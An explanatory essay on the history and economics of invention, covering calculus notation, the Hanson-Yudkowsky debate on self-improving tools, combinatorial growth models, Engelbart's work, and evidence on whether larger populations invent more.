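Suppose a circular ripple has radius r and area A = πr², and the radius grows by 2 centimetres a second. In Leibniz's notation, dA/dt = dA/dr × dr/dt, which is easy to remember because it looks like cancelling a fraction. When r is 5 centimetres, the area grows by 2π × 5 × 2, or about 63 square centimetres a second. Newton would write Ȧ = 2πrṙ and get the same answer just as quickly. The dots become awkward when a quantity depends on several variables, as many did in eighteenth-century physics. The height of a vibrating string, for example, depends on both the time and the position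 along the string, and a dot doesn't show which of these is changing.

In 1708 John Keill accused Leibniz of plagiarizing Newton, and the quarrel helped divide British mathematicians from those on the Continent. Many histories say that the British then fell behind because they were loyal to Newton's dot notation and his geometry. In 1972 Morris Kline called their contributions "trivial" compared with those of Continental mathematicians. According to The Open University, the dy/dx notation came into use in England only in the 1820s, after a campaign that involved the computing pioneer Charles Babbage.

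In *La época del punto*, Guicciardini (2007) traces this story to the campaigners themselves, who included the mathematician John Playfair (William's brother) and the members of Cambridge's Analytical Society. As reformers, they had an interest in making the past look bad. The historian Joan Richards adds that later mathematicians judged the British by their own preference for abstract algebra, which the British had not shared.

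The evidence for a complete decline is also poor. Brook Taylor published the Taylor series in 1715, and mathematicians across Europe learned to use it. Colin Maclaurin twice won prizes from the French Academy of Sciences. His *Treatise of Fluxions* of 1742 has a reputation as an unreadable work in the style of ancient geometry, but Judith Grabiner found that its second half is largely about symbolic calculation and that the book influenced French mathematicians such as Alexis Clairaut. In *The Reception of Newton's Method of Series and Fluxions in Eighteenth-Century Europe*, Guicciardini calls the traditional view "not altogether wrong" but in need of revision.

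The best evidence for Leibniz's notation is that Continental mathematicians used it even when they agreed with Newton. Jean le Rond d'Alembert and others preferred to base calculus on limits, which they associated with Newton, rather than on infinitesimals, but they still wrote it in Leibniz's symbols. Dutch scholars were sympathetic to Newton's physics, and a Dutch journal took his side in his quarrel with Leibniz, but few people there adopted his version of calculus. Habit may explain some of this, since people rarely give up symbols they learned as students.

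Newton's secrecy probably held back British mathematics more than his dot notation did. He finished his main treatise on calculus in 1671, but it was not printed until 1736, when it was useful only to beginners. Leibniz published in 1684, and by the 1690s the Bernoulli brothers and a group of French mathematicians were using and extending his method. The Continent also had institutions such as the academy at St Petersburg, which employed Leonhard Euler and several other leading mathematicians. A better notation would have helped the British with problems in several variables, but it would not have made up for the delay in publication or created posts for mathematicians like Euler.

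## When do tools that improve tools produce accelerating growth?

Tools that help people make better tools can keep speeding up growth only if each improvement leads to at least one more of the same size and people can test new possibilities as fast as they appear. Both conditions seem to have been rare.

The economist Robin Hanson described the basic loop in a 2008 blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Aid can run in a cycle, as when a lathe cuts the screws for a more accurate lathe. When the cycles are short and the aid is strong, a set of tools may improve very quickly in what Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. He thinks such storms usually run out soon, and that no more than three have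 substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He lists the last three big transitions as the arrival of humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago and industry about two hundred years ago.

An example from Yudkowsky shows how self-improvement can level off. An optimizing compiler rewrites programs so that they run faster, and a programmer can run it on its own code. Suppose this makes the compiler 20% faster. It can then find a few more improvements in the same time, which bring the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%. The total never passes 25%, because 1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + ... = 1.25. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, in this case 0.2. The gains shrink each round and their total is limited if k is below 1, but they grow each round if k is above 1.

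Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what had caused the great exceptions. Yudkowsky emphasized changes to the process of improvement itself, such as writing and science. Hanson replied that writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He thought people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. For industry, he guessed that networks of science-like specialists mattered most, and that these could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. In Yudkowsky's later account of farming, crop surpluses supported cities, and people in the cities invented writing. The dates support this order, because farming is several thousand years older than the Uruk tablets, though the clay tokens may be about as old as farming.

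### Ten tools and their pairs

Most formal models of this process assume that people invent by combining things they already have. Suppose people have ten tools, and in each period 1% of the possible pairs yield a new tool. Ten tools make 45 pairs, so people invent 0.45 tools in the first period, or about one every two periods. Each new tool can be paired with all the others. M tools make M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of tools roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

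| Period | Tools | Possible pairs | New tools by the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 147 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 28.6 | 395 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 68.8 | 2,334 | 23 |
| 25 | 1,584 | 1.25 million | 12,540 |
| 27 | 1 million | 512 billion | 5.1 billion |

The number of tools takes nearly twelve periods to double for the first time, about six to double again and about three to double a third time. This is faster than exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. If invention happens continuously rather than in steps, the number of tools becomes infinite after about 21 periods, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nothing real can become infinite, so the rule must stop applying before then.

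The calculation assumes that people can return to an old pair of tools and get something new from it. If they get only one try at each pair, a stock of ten tools barely grows. The first 45 pairs yield 0.45 tools, which create about five new pairs. Those pairs yield another 0.05 tools, and invention stops at about 10.5 tools.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, also assumes one try per pair and a 1% success rate, but starts with 100 ideas. Their 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas. The next round's 6,076 untested pairs yield 61 more, and by the sixth round the number of ideas is growing explosively. The two examples differ in Yudkowsky's k, the number of further tools each new tool leads to. A new tool pairs with every existing one, so with a 1% success rate, k is about 0.1 when there are ten tools and more than one when there are over a hundred. With one try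 per pair, a society needs to start with about 51 tools to get past that point. All these numbers are invented, but they show how accelerating growth could depend on an economy reaching a critical size, as Hanson suggested for industry, without anyone becoming a better inventor.

### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. He and his colleagues turned the idea into an equation, known as TAP (the theory of the adjacent possible), which allows combinations of any size:

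M(t + 1) = (1 − μ)M(t) + α₁C(M, 1) + α₂C(M, 2) + α₃C(M, 3) + ...

M is the number of things in existence, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. αᵢ is the share of combinations of i things that succeed, and it gets smaller as i grows because joining many parts is harder. μ is the share of existing things that disappear each period. In the pairs example, α₂ is 0.01, and the other α values and μ are zero.

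Ten tools can form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four. *The TAP equation* (2022) explains that growth is much faster than exponential because new tools increase both the number of groups of each size and the number of possible sizes. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) describes the result as "glacial" growth for a long time, followed by a steep rise.

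Losses can prevent the rise. Suppose that people in the pairs example forget 5% of their tools each period. With ten tools, they lose 0.5 and gain 0.45, so the stock shrinks until nothing is left. With twelve, they lose 0.6 and gain 0.66, and the stock eventually explodes. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (Andrecut, 2023) adds location to the equation, so that innovation spreads in waves. Local fluctuations can then sustain invention or lead to extinction. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions earlier work in which the ageing of existing elements prevents the singularity in some cases.

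According to Andrecut, the theory began as an attempt to explain the sudden growth of the industrial revolution. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* discusses a 2019 working paper by Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman, who argue that random tinkering would inevitably have produced such a revolution somewhere at some time. They don't claim to explain why it happened in eighteenth-century Britain.

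The evidence that TAP describes actual history is thin. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* reports that the equation roughly fits the growing complexity of tools since *Australopithecus*, of molecules, and of living species. Many equations produce a long flat stretch and then a steep rise, and researchers can choose the α values to suit the case, so this wide fit is weak support for the claim by TAP's supporters that they have found something fundamental. The unlimited version also conflicts with recent history, because income per person in leading economies has grown at a fairly steady rate for about a hundred years while the number of things people could combine has kept growing.

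### When people cannot test every pair

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Martin Weitzman proposed an explanation for the steady growth. He compared inventors to an agricultural research station that develops new plant varieties by crossing old ones. He argued that growth is ultimately limited more by people's ability to turn many potential ideas into usable ones than by their ability to generate ideas.

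*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* assumes that testing a pair costs $1 million. At that price, the output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would have paid for 21 million tests. That is enough to test every untested pair in the first few rounds of the essay's example, but by the sixth round there are well over a hundred million untested pairs.

The same thing happens with ten tools if people can test only a limited number of pairs. The table compares no limit, a fixed limit of 500 pairs per period, and a limit of 15 pairs for every tool that people already have:

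| Period | Tools, no limit | Tools, 500 pairs per period | Tools, 15 pairs per existing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 20 | 69 | 53 | 57 |
| 25 | 1,584 | 78 | 115 |
| 28 | 5.1 billion | 93 | 174 |

Neither limit matters until period 16, when there are over 500 possible pairs. After that, the fixed limit allows five new tools per period, so the growth rate falls from 15% to about 5% by period 28. Under the other limit, each tool allows 15 tests per period, which yield 0.15 new tools, so growth continues at 15% per period. This is close to Weitzman's explanation of steady growth, in which an economy spends part of what its technologies earn on research.

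A single better way of testing raises the rate of invention, but doesn't make that rate keep rising. If a new method of calculation let people test 1,000 pairs per period instead of 500, they would invent ten tools per period instead of five, but the number of tools would still rise in a straight line. Growth would accelerate only if people kept finding better methods, with each one making the next easier to find.

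*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) offers another explanation, based on the quality of new combinations. Suppose quality follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. An inventor then has to try two combinations on average to beat a quality of 0, about six to beat 1, and more than three million to beat 5. So as technology improves, a smaller share of combinations is useful, while the number of possible combinations grows.

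The growing difficulty of finding a better combination can balance the rapid growth in the number of combinations. In a simple model, the chance that a combination's quality exceeds x is proportional to e^(−x), so the best of K combinations has a quality of about ln K. N ingredients give about 2^N combinations, so the best has a quality of about 0.69N. Each new ingredient doubles the number of combinations but raises the best quality by only about 0.69. If the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage, so does the quality of the best combination.

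Jones's balance requires people to sort through the combinations using almost no resources, yet even 266 ideas can combine in about 10^80 ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that progress in this model would slow if every attempt used up resources. The essay compares this sorting to the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of his own work, in which useless combinations hardly ever came to mind and he chose only among promising ones. He may have been right about himself, but it is unclear whether a whole society can sort ideas this way as their number grows.

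### Stepping stones

These equations count tools without considering what each is for. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, let a computer invent logic circuits, whose usefulness it could check exactly. The simulation usually began with one component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. It then repeated three steps:

1. The computer randomly wired together between two and twelve existing components.
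2. It compared the new circuit with a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them.
3. If the circuit met a need better than any existing one, or did the same job with fewer parts, the computer kept it as a component for later circuits.

Given a list of needs chosen to help build adding circuits, the computer found within 64,000 steps a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. This circuit computes one of more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same numbers of inputs and outputs, so the computer had practically no chance of finding it by wiring up gates at random. It succeeded because circuits that met simpler needs became parts of more complex ones. When Arthur and Polak removed only the "full adder", which adds three binary digits, from the list of needs, the computer didn't find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

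Progress came in bursts. After the computer found a circuit for "or", versions with more inputs soon followed. New circuits could also make whole groups of old ones obsolete, so the number in use sometimes fell. A broad list of needs slowed the search for any particular complex circuit, and some runs took over 675,000 steps to find a 4-bit adder. The method also worked poorly when the needs were random functions, because simpler circuits were of little use in building harder ones.

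Compounding has stricter conditions in the simulation than in the equations. It requires many components, and somebody must also want the intermediate inventions for their own sake. Arthur and Polak give the example of radio, in which the amplifier of 1912 led to the oscillator and eventually to broadcasting. Similarly, Descartes used coordinate systems to solve an ancient geometry problem decades before Newton used Descartes's equations to develop calculus. But the simulation combines parts at random and uses a list of needs that Arthur and Polak wrote in advance, whereas real inventors rarely combine parts at random, and their needs change as technology does.

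### Inventing a method of inventing

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". Breeders self-pollinate corn plants for several generations to create uniform inbred lines, then cross different lines to produce vigorous plants. A hybrid that does well in Iowa may do badly in Alabama, so breeders had to repeat the procedure for each region. Griliches found that suitable hybrids reached Alabama years later than Iowa, partly because seed companies began with the markets where they expected to earn the most.

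Corn breeders also faced Weitzman's problem of too many combinations. Many early commercial hybrids combined four inbred lines, A, B, C and D. The breeder crossed A with B and C with D, then crossed the two offspring with each other. Ten lines allow 45 two-line crosses but 630 four-line crosses, too many to grow and compare properly. In 1934 the breeder Merle Jenkins proposed estimating the yield of a four-line cross by averaging the yields of A × C, A × D, B × C and B × D. Breeders could then test the 45 two-line crosses in the field and estimate the 630 four-line yields on paper. This cognitive technology eased the limit on testing, with some loss of accuracy.

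A method of inventing doesn't necessarily create an aiding cycle. Better corn feeds people and livestock but does very little to improve corn breeding. A method can therefore make inventors in one field much more productive while k stays close to zero.

In 2018 the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern distinguished between methods of inventing that serve one field and those that serve many. Optical lenses, for example, were useful in spectacles but also led to microscopes and telescopes, which opened up new areas of research. (They mainly wanted to know whether deep learning could become a general method of this kind.) The more fields a method serves, the more likely it is that one of them will produce something that improves the method itself, though none may do so.

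### Engelbart's attempt

Douglas Engelbart tried to create an aiding cycle deliberately. In October 1962, as an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, he published *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report on using computers to make people better at solving complex problems. He thought a person's abilities depend on language, tools, methods and training together, so he wanted to improve all four. To show how much a tool matters, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He proposed helping computer programmers first, since they could use their improved abilities to improve the system.

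For years, Engelbart led a team that used its own tools to develop better ones. In 1968 he demonstrated the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw a computer mouse, linked documents and video conferencing, all of which were new to the public.

Hanson used Engelbart's team as a test of whether a small group could pull far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools. He imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools to itself until it can suddenly take over most industries. Engelbart never claimed his team could do anything like this, but he understood earlier than almost anyone how computer tools could improve one another, and he had a skilled team to pursue the idea. The team's tools still don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team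 dispersed.

### Why no takeoff followed

Hanson's explanation is that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubts that traveling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A brief look would have given him the main ideas but not the many small fixes that make a tool work well.

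Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's tools helped with too little of the work. A word processor makes it easier to move a paragraph, but most of the work of writing is thinking of something worth saying. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much effort writers spend struggling with a typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would be only 2%. Yudkowsky also thinks Engelbart designed for users like himself, and that his tools couldn't turn ordinary users into people like him.

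Yudkowsky adds that a small team gets most of its technology from outside. Engelbart's team, for example, relied on others for its computer hardware. If a team produces 1% of the progress it uses, making its members 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Both effects keep k well below 1.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computer tools make an office worker only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how much of the gain people can reinvest in making better tools. An accountant who finishes the payroll in half the time doesn't thereby improve the next spreadsheet program. His distinction is sound, but his percentages were guesses. He also acknowledged that his account of Engelbart's thinking relied heavily on inference from a single paper.

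Both explanations could be true, since a team could be held back by needing many small insights from outside and by having tools that don't help with the hardest thinking. But they lead to different expectations about a tool that did improve thinking itself. Yudkowsky imagined a mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with every click, and said this might have led to a takeoff. He expects self-improving AI to be more like that imaginary mouse than the real one. Hanson doubts that even such a tool would free a small group from its dependence on everyone else's discoveries.

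Engelbart's history can't settle the disagreement, because his tools didn't improve thinking in this way. His team also lost its funding, which makes its history a poor test of how far it could have gone. His achievements are easier to see outside his laboratory, where many other people adopted the mouse and linked documents, improved them and found new uses for them. Yudkowsky describes this as a broad, slow cascade that became part of ordinary economic growth.

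## Do larger populations produce more inventions?

Larger populations probably produce more inventions, provided people can learn from one another. Economists have a good theoretical reason to expect this. But the historical evidence is weaker than it first appears, and some of the most populous societies went centuries without leading the world in technology.

The theory starts from the fact that ideas, unlike most other goods, are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that giving a computer to each of a million workers takes a million computers, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once. If one person in a million has a useful idea each year, a country of one million people gets one new idea a year, while a country of 100 million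 gets 100, and everyone there can use all of them.

Ideas cross borders, so big countries need not be richer than small ones. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use the inventions of at least as many people. The relevant population should be everyone whose ideas can reach a place.

### Jones's growth equation

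The usual mathematical form of the argument comes from the economist Charles Jones, who developed it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is how much people add to it per year.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ sets the general productivity of research.
- λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is ½, it takes four times as many.
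- φ is the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones. If φ is positive, old ideas help. If it is negative, they make new ideas harder to find, perhaps because people found the easy ones first.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the stock, g = δL^λ/A^(1−φ). This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1 − φ)g, so g = λn/(1 − φ).

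Jones says that λ = 1 and φ = −2 roughly fit data for the whole US economy. With these values, if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, the stock of ideas grows by 4%/3, or about 1.3% a year. The stock doubles in about 52 years, during which the number of researchers grows eightfold.

If the number of researchers stops rising, they keep finding new ideas, but growth fades:

| Years later | Stock of ideas if researchers keep increasing by 4% a year | Stock of ideas if their number stays constant | Growth rate if their number stays constant |
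|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33% |
| 25 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 0.67% |
| 50 | 1.95 | 1.44 | 0.44% |
| 100 | 3.79 | 1.71 | 0.27% |

The fading depends on φ being less than 1. In an earlier group of models, φ was exactly 1, so a constant number of researchers produced constant growth and a rising number produced accelerating growth. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, considers that prediction inconsistent with the twentieth century, when the number of researchers rose but growth did not keep accelerating.

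Other economists tried to explain steady growth without relying on population growth. In their models, a larger population creates more kinds of products, so the number of researchers working on each product stays the same. Jones shows that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. Growth accelerates again if the number of products rises more slowly than that, and depends on population growth if it rises faster. It is hard to see why real economies would keep to the exact proportion.

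Even if Jones is right about the long run, other factors can matter more for decades. He estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US economic growth since 1950, and that the rest came from better education, a better allocation of people and resources, and a rising share of people doing research. None of these improvements can continue forever. The share of people doing research, for example, can't go above 100%.

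### If the population shrinks

In many rich countries, women now have fewer than two children on average. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asks what would happen to the stock of ideas if the world's population fell indefinitely.

If the population falls by 1% a year and the amount of research falls with it, next year's research is 99% of this year's, the year after's is about 98%, and so on. All future research then adds up to only about 100 times this year's amount. If incomes initially grow by 1% a year, Jones calculates that they would eventually level off at 60% to 90% above today's. In the older models, where φ is 1, they would level off at about 2.7 times today's. He calls both outcomes the Empty Planet result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

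In this model, a shrinking population is a much bigger problem than a small one. A constant population, however small, keeps adding ideas without limit, though more and more slowly.

Jones works out what would follow if the population declined forever, but he doesn't claim that it will. Fertility might recover, or groups that have more children might become a larger share of the population. Much talent also goes unused. Jones asks how many gifted researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors. Bringing such people into research could increase the number of researchers for a long time, even as the population fell.

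### A million years of population figures

Kremer tested the link between population and invention over a much longer period by combining two assumptions. The first is that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on population size, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until people have only just enough to live on, so better technology, such as farming, increases the population without making people richer.

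Under these assumptions, a larger population produces more inventions, which make it possible to feed more people. Population then grows faster than exponentially, because its growth rate rises with its size. If a population of 100 million grows by 0.05% a year, a population of 200 million should grow by 0.1%.

Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back to 1,000,000 BC, mostly from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He found that annual growth rose by roughly 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people:

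| Date | Population (millions) | Estimated annual growth until the next date in his data | Growth at 0.52 points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Three electrical engineers had noticed the same pattern in 1960 and extrapolated it to conclude, presumably as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But the population's growth rate was already falling by the 1970s. Kremer's fuller model accounts for this decline. Population can't increase arbitrarily fast, so technology eventually grows faster than population and incomes rise, and people with higher incomes tend to have fewer children.

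### How good are the figures?

The older population figures are mostly guesses. McEvedy and Jones admitted they had almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, and in many places they seem to have estimated the population from the kind of economy they thought existed there. This is a serious problem for Kremer, who uses population as evidence of technology. Kremer argues, though, that their errors probably worked against him, because they assumed population jumped after a major invention and then levelled off.

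In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel writes that, as far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also found very little support in archaeological estimates for steadily accelerating growth before the Industrial Revolution. A single jump in growth around that time fits the evidence at least as well.

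The apparent acceleration in population growth before 1600 depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. According to Kremer, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. But if there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the two rates would be about 0.042% and 0.047%. Estimates of the world's population at that time are too uncertain to rule out the higher figure.

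The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that throwing out bad data leaves both explanations with less evidence. He also pointed out that growth accelerated repeatedly after 1500, when the figures are better, which doesn't look like a single jump. This is a reasonable defence of gradual acceleration, but it is much weaker support for Kremer's explanation, because growth after 1500 could have accelerated for many reasons besides the number of potential inventors.

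### Five regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's second test avoids much of the uncertainty about dates. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five started with similar technology and population density, the largest region had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

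| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked several tools that mainland Australians used, such as the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

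That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It assumes that every order would be equally likely if population had no effect, but a larger region has other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. People had also lived in the Old World far longer than in the Americas. Kremer's model also matches the order of the regions much better than their population densities. When he sets it to produce the Old World's density, it gives the Americas only 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of his estimate for 1500.

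### Can a small population lose its technology?

Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. Kremer's simple model can't explain this loss, because in the model a small population invents slowly but never loses technologies it already has.

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the last one. Most copies fall short of the original, but a few turn out better by luck or insight, and with more people trying, the best copy is likely to be better. If a typical copy falls short by α, and β measures how much copies vary, the group's average skill changes each generation by

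−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

where N is the number of people learning the skill. Skill declines when N is too small. For an easy skill, with α three times β, a dozen learners are enough to maintain it. If α is seven times β, it takes more than 600, and if α is nine times β, more than 4,500. Henrich argued that rising seas had left Tasmania, with perhaps 4,000 people, too few learners to keep its more difficult skills.

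The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that a simpler toolkit may have suited Tasmania's conditions. Hunter-gatherers tend to have complex equipment where food is scarce or hard to catch for part of the year. Some of the supposed losses are also doubtful. Kremer and others list fire-making among the skills Tasmanians lacked, but the botanist Beth Gott argued in 2002 that the historical records don't establish this. The loss of bone tools is well documented, but one island isn't enough evidence to tell whether a small population caused it.

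### Ten islands

In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten island societies in the Pacific around the time of early European contact. All ten got food from the sea, so their needs were more alike than those of hunter-gatherers on different continents. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71.

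The relationship between population and the number of kinds of tools is far from exact. The Trobriand Islands had about 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tools, while Tikopia had only 1,500 people and 22 kinds. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but fewer than six times as many kinds of tools. This fits Henrich's model, in which each doubling of the population adds the same amount to skill, better than it fits the idea that twice as many people invent twice as much.

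Studies of other societies have had mixed results. Mark Collard and colleagues found that the difficulty of the environment predicted hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population did, but they later found an effect of population among small-scale farmers and herders. In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Collard and two colleagues argued that the evidence as a whole does not support population size as an explanation of past cultural change. They also criticized models like Henrich's for assuming that learners can find and copy the best person in the group. If children mostly learn a craft from a parent, the number of experts elsewhere on the island matters much less.

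### Arrowheads and paper planes

Experimenters can change the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They showed the players how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and in later rounds the players could learn from one another. Larger groups improved their designs more often, lost less of what they had learned and were more likely to keep both skills.

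Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) found nearly the opposite with paper planes. Before making their own, each participant could look at planes by one, two or four people from the previous "generation". Those who could see four planes had better examples available, but the planes flew farther over the generations only in chains where each person saw a single plane. Even these chains improved no more than individuals who practised alone. Fay and colleagues suggest that seeing several planes at once may have overloaded people's memory and made it harder to copy the best one.

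The tasks may explain the difference. Anyone can throw a paper plane, see what goes wrong and fold another, so an example from someone else adds little. The steps for making a good net are harder to discover alone. In an experiment published in 2014, Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues used another task that is hard to work out alone, recreating a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. After ten generations, participants who could learn from five people did far better than those who could learn from only one.

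These experiments show that having more people to learn from can help or hurt learners, depending on what they are learning. The experiments can't show how large the effect would be for thousands of people over many centuries.

### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) use the term "collective brain" for a society whose members learn from one another and combine what they know. They argue that its rate of innovation depends on how many people it has, how well connected they are, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how varied their ideas and methods are. A large population of isolated villages may therefore invent less than a smaller one whose members travel, trade and talk.

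Henrich illustrates the value of connections with two imaginary groups. In one, each person has a 1 in 10 chance of inventing a certain trick in their lifetime but has only one friend to learn from. In the other, the chance is 1 in 1,000 but everyone has ten friends. A person whose friend knows the trick has a 50% chance of learning it. Once the trick has had time to spread, about 18% of the first group know it, compared with 99.9% of the second, even though people in the second group are a hundred times less likely to invent it themselves.

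But more connections aren't always better. In a later experiment, Derex and Boyd found that partly connected groups reached more complex solutions than groups whose members could all see each other's work. The fully connected groups tended to settle on one approach too early.

Cognitive technologies can play a large role under this account. Writing lets people learn from others they never meet, and good notation makes copying errors less likely. The German schoolmasters who took commercial arithmetic to Antwerp added very little to the city's population, but they gave its merchants access to two centuries of Italian practice.

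### Why populous societies did not always lead

China is the hardest case to explain by population size alone. In the figures Kremer uses, China had about 160 million people in 1600, when England had about 4 million. Chinese inventors had produced paper, printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass centuries earlier, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain.

Kremer suggests that poorer people may have less chance to invent. On a fixed amount of land, more people means less income per person. With the values he considers reasonable, doubling the population reduces income per person by about a fifth. If each person's chance of inventing falls by the same proportion, the larger population still invents about 60% more. It would invent less only if that chance rose faster than the cube of income. Kremer concludes that countries with more people may not invent more than other countries,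 even if the world as a whole invents more as its population grows.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasizes what people know and who has access to it. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he divides useful knowledge into knowledge of how nature behaves and knowledge of how to do things. People can discover a technique without understanding it, but then they have trouble improving it. In the early nineteenth century, for example, Nicolas Appert learned to preserve food by heating it in sealed containers, but he didn't know why this worked. After Louis Pasteur showed that microbes spoil food, researchers could work out systematically how hot each food had to be and for how long.

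Mokyr argues that eighteenth-century Europeans, especially the British, became unusually good at connecting the two kinds of knowledge. Encyclopedias, scientific societies and public lectures made it easier for craftsmen to learn what scholars knew, and scholars took more interest in practical problems. He also thinks that Europe's political divisions helped, because a thinker who angered one ruler could move to another country and still write to the same colleagues. In China, ambitious young men studied classical texts for the examinations that led to government posts, so they had little reason to work on machines.

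On this view, the L in Jones's equation can differ greatly from the population. If one person in 100,000 was trying to improve techniques and had good access to what others knew, a country of 160 million would have had 1,600 such people. At one in 1,000, a country of 4 million would have had 4,000. These shares are hypothetical, and historians have no reliable count for either country.

Other historians explain Britain's lead differently. Kenneth Pomeranz emphasizes its accessible coal and its access to land in the Americas, while Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap fuel made labour-saving machines worth inventing there. Both explanations are compatible with Mokyr's, because a craftsman needs a reason to build a machine as well as the knowledge to do it. It is very difficult to tell how much each factor contributed, because there was only one first industrial revolution to study.

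## Does a field advance faster when more people work in it?

A field with more researchers usually makes more progress in total but less per person, and it may not make important discoveries any sooner. Suppose 100 researchers make ten advances a year, one of them major. If the field grows to 200 people who make 15 advances a year, still with only one major, total progress rises by half, but progress per person falls by a quarter and major discoveries come no faster.

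People who disagree about whether science is slowing down often use different measures. Economists mostly study research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the research effort that produced it.

### More effort for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates research productivity for computer chips, crops, medicine and the US economy as a whole. It measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives a rough number of researchers.

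| Area | Change in research effort | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18 times as much | Transistors per chip grew steadily by about 35% a year |
| Four US crops, 1969–2009 | From 3 to about 25 times as much, depending on the crop and the measure | Yields grew by roughly 1.5% a year |
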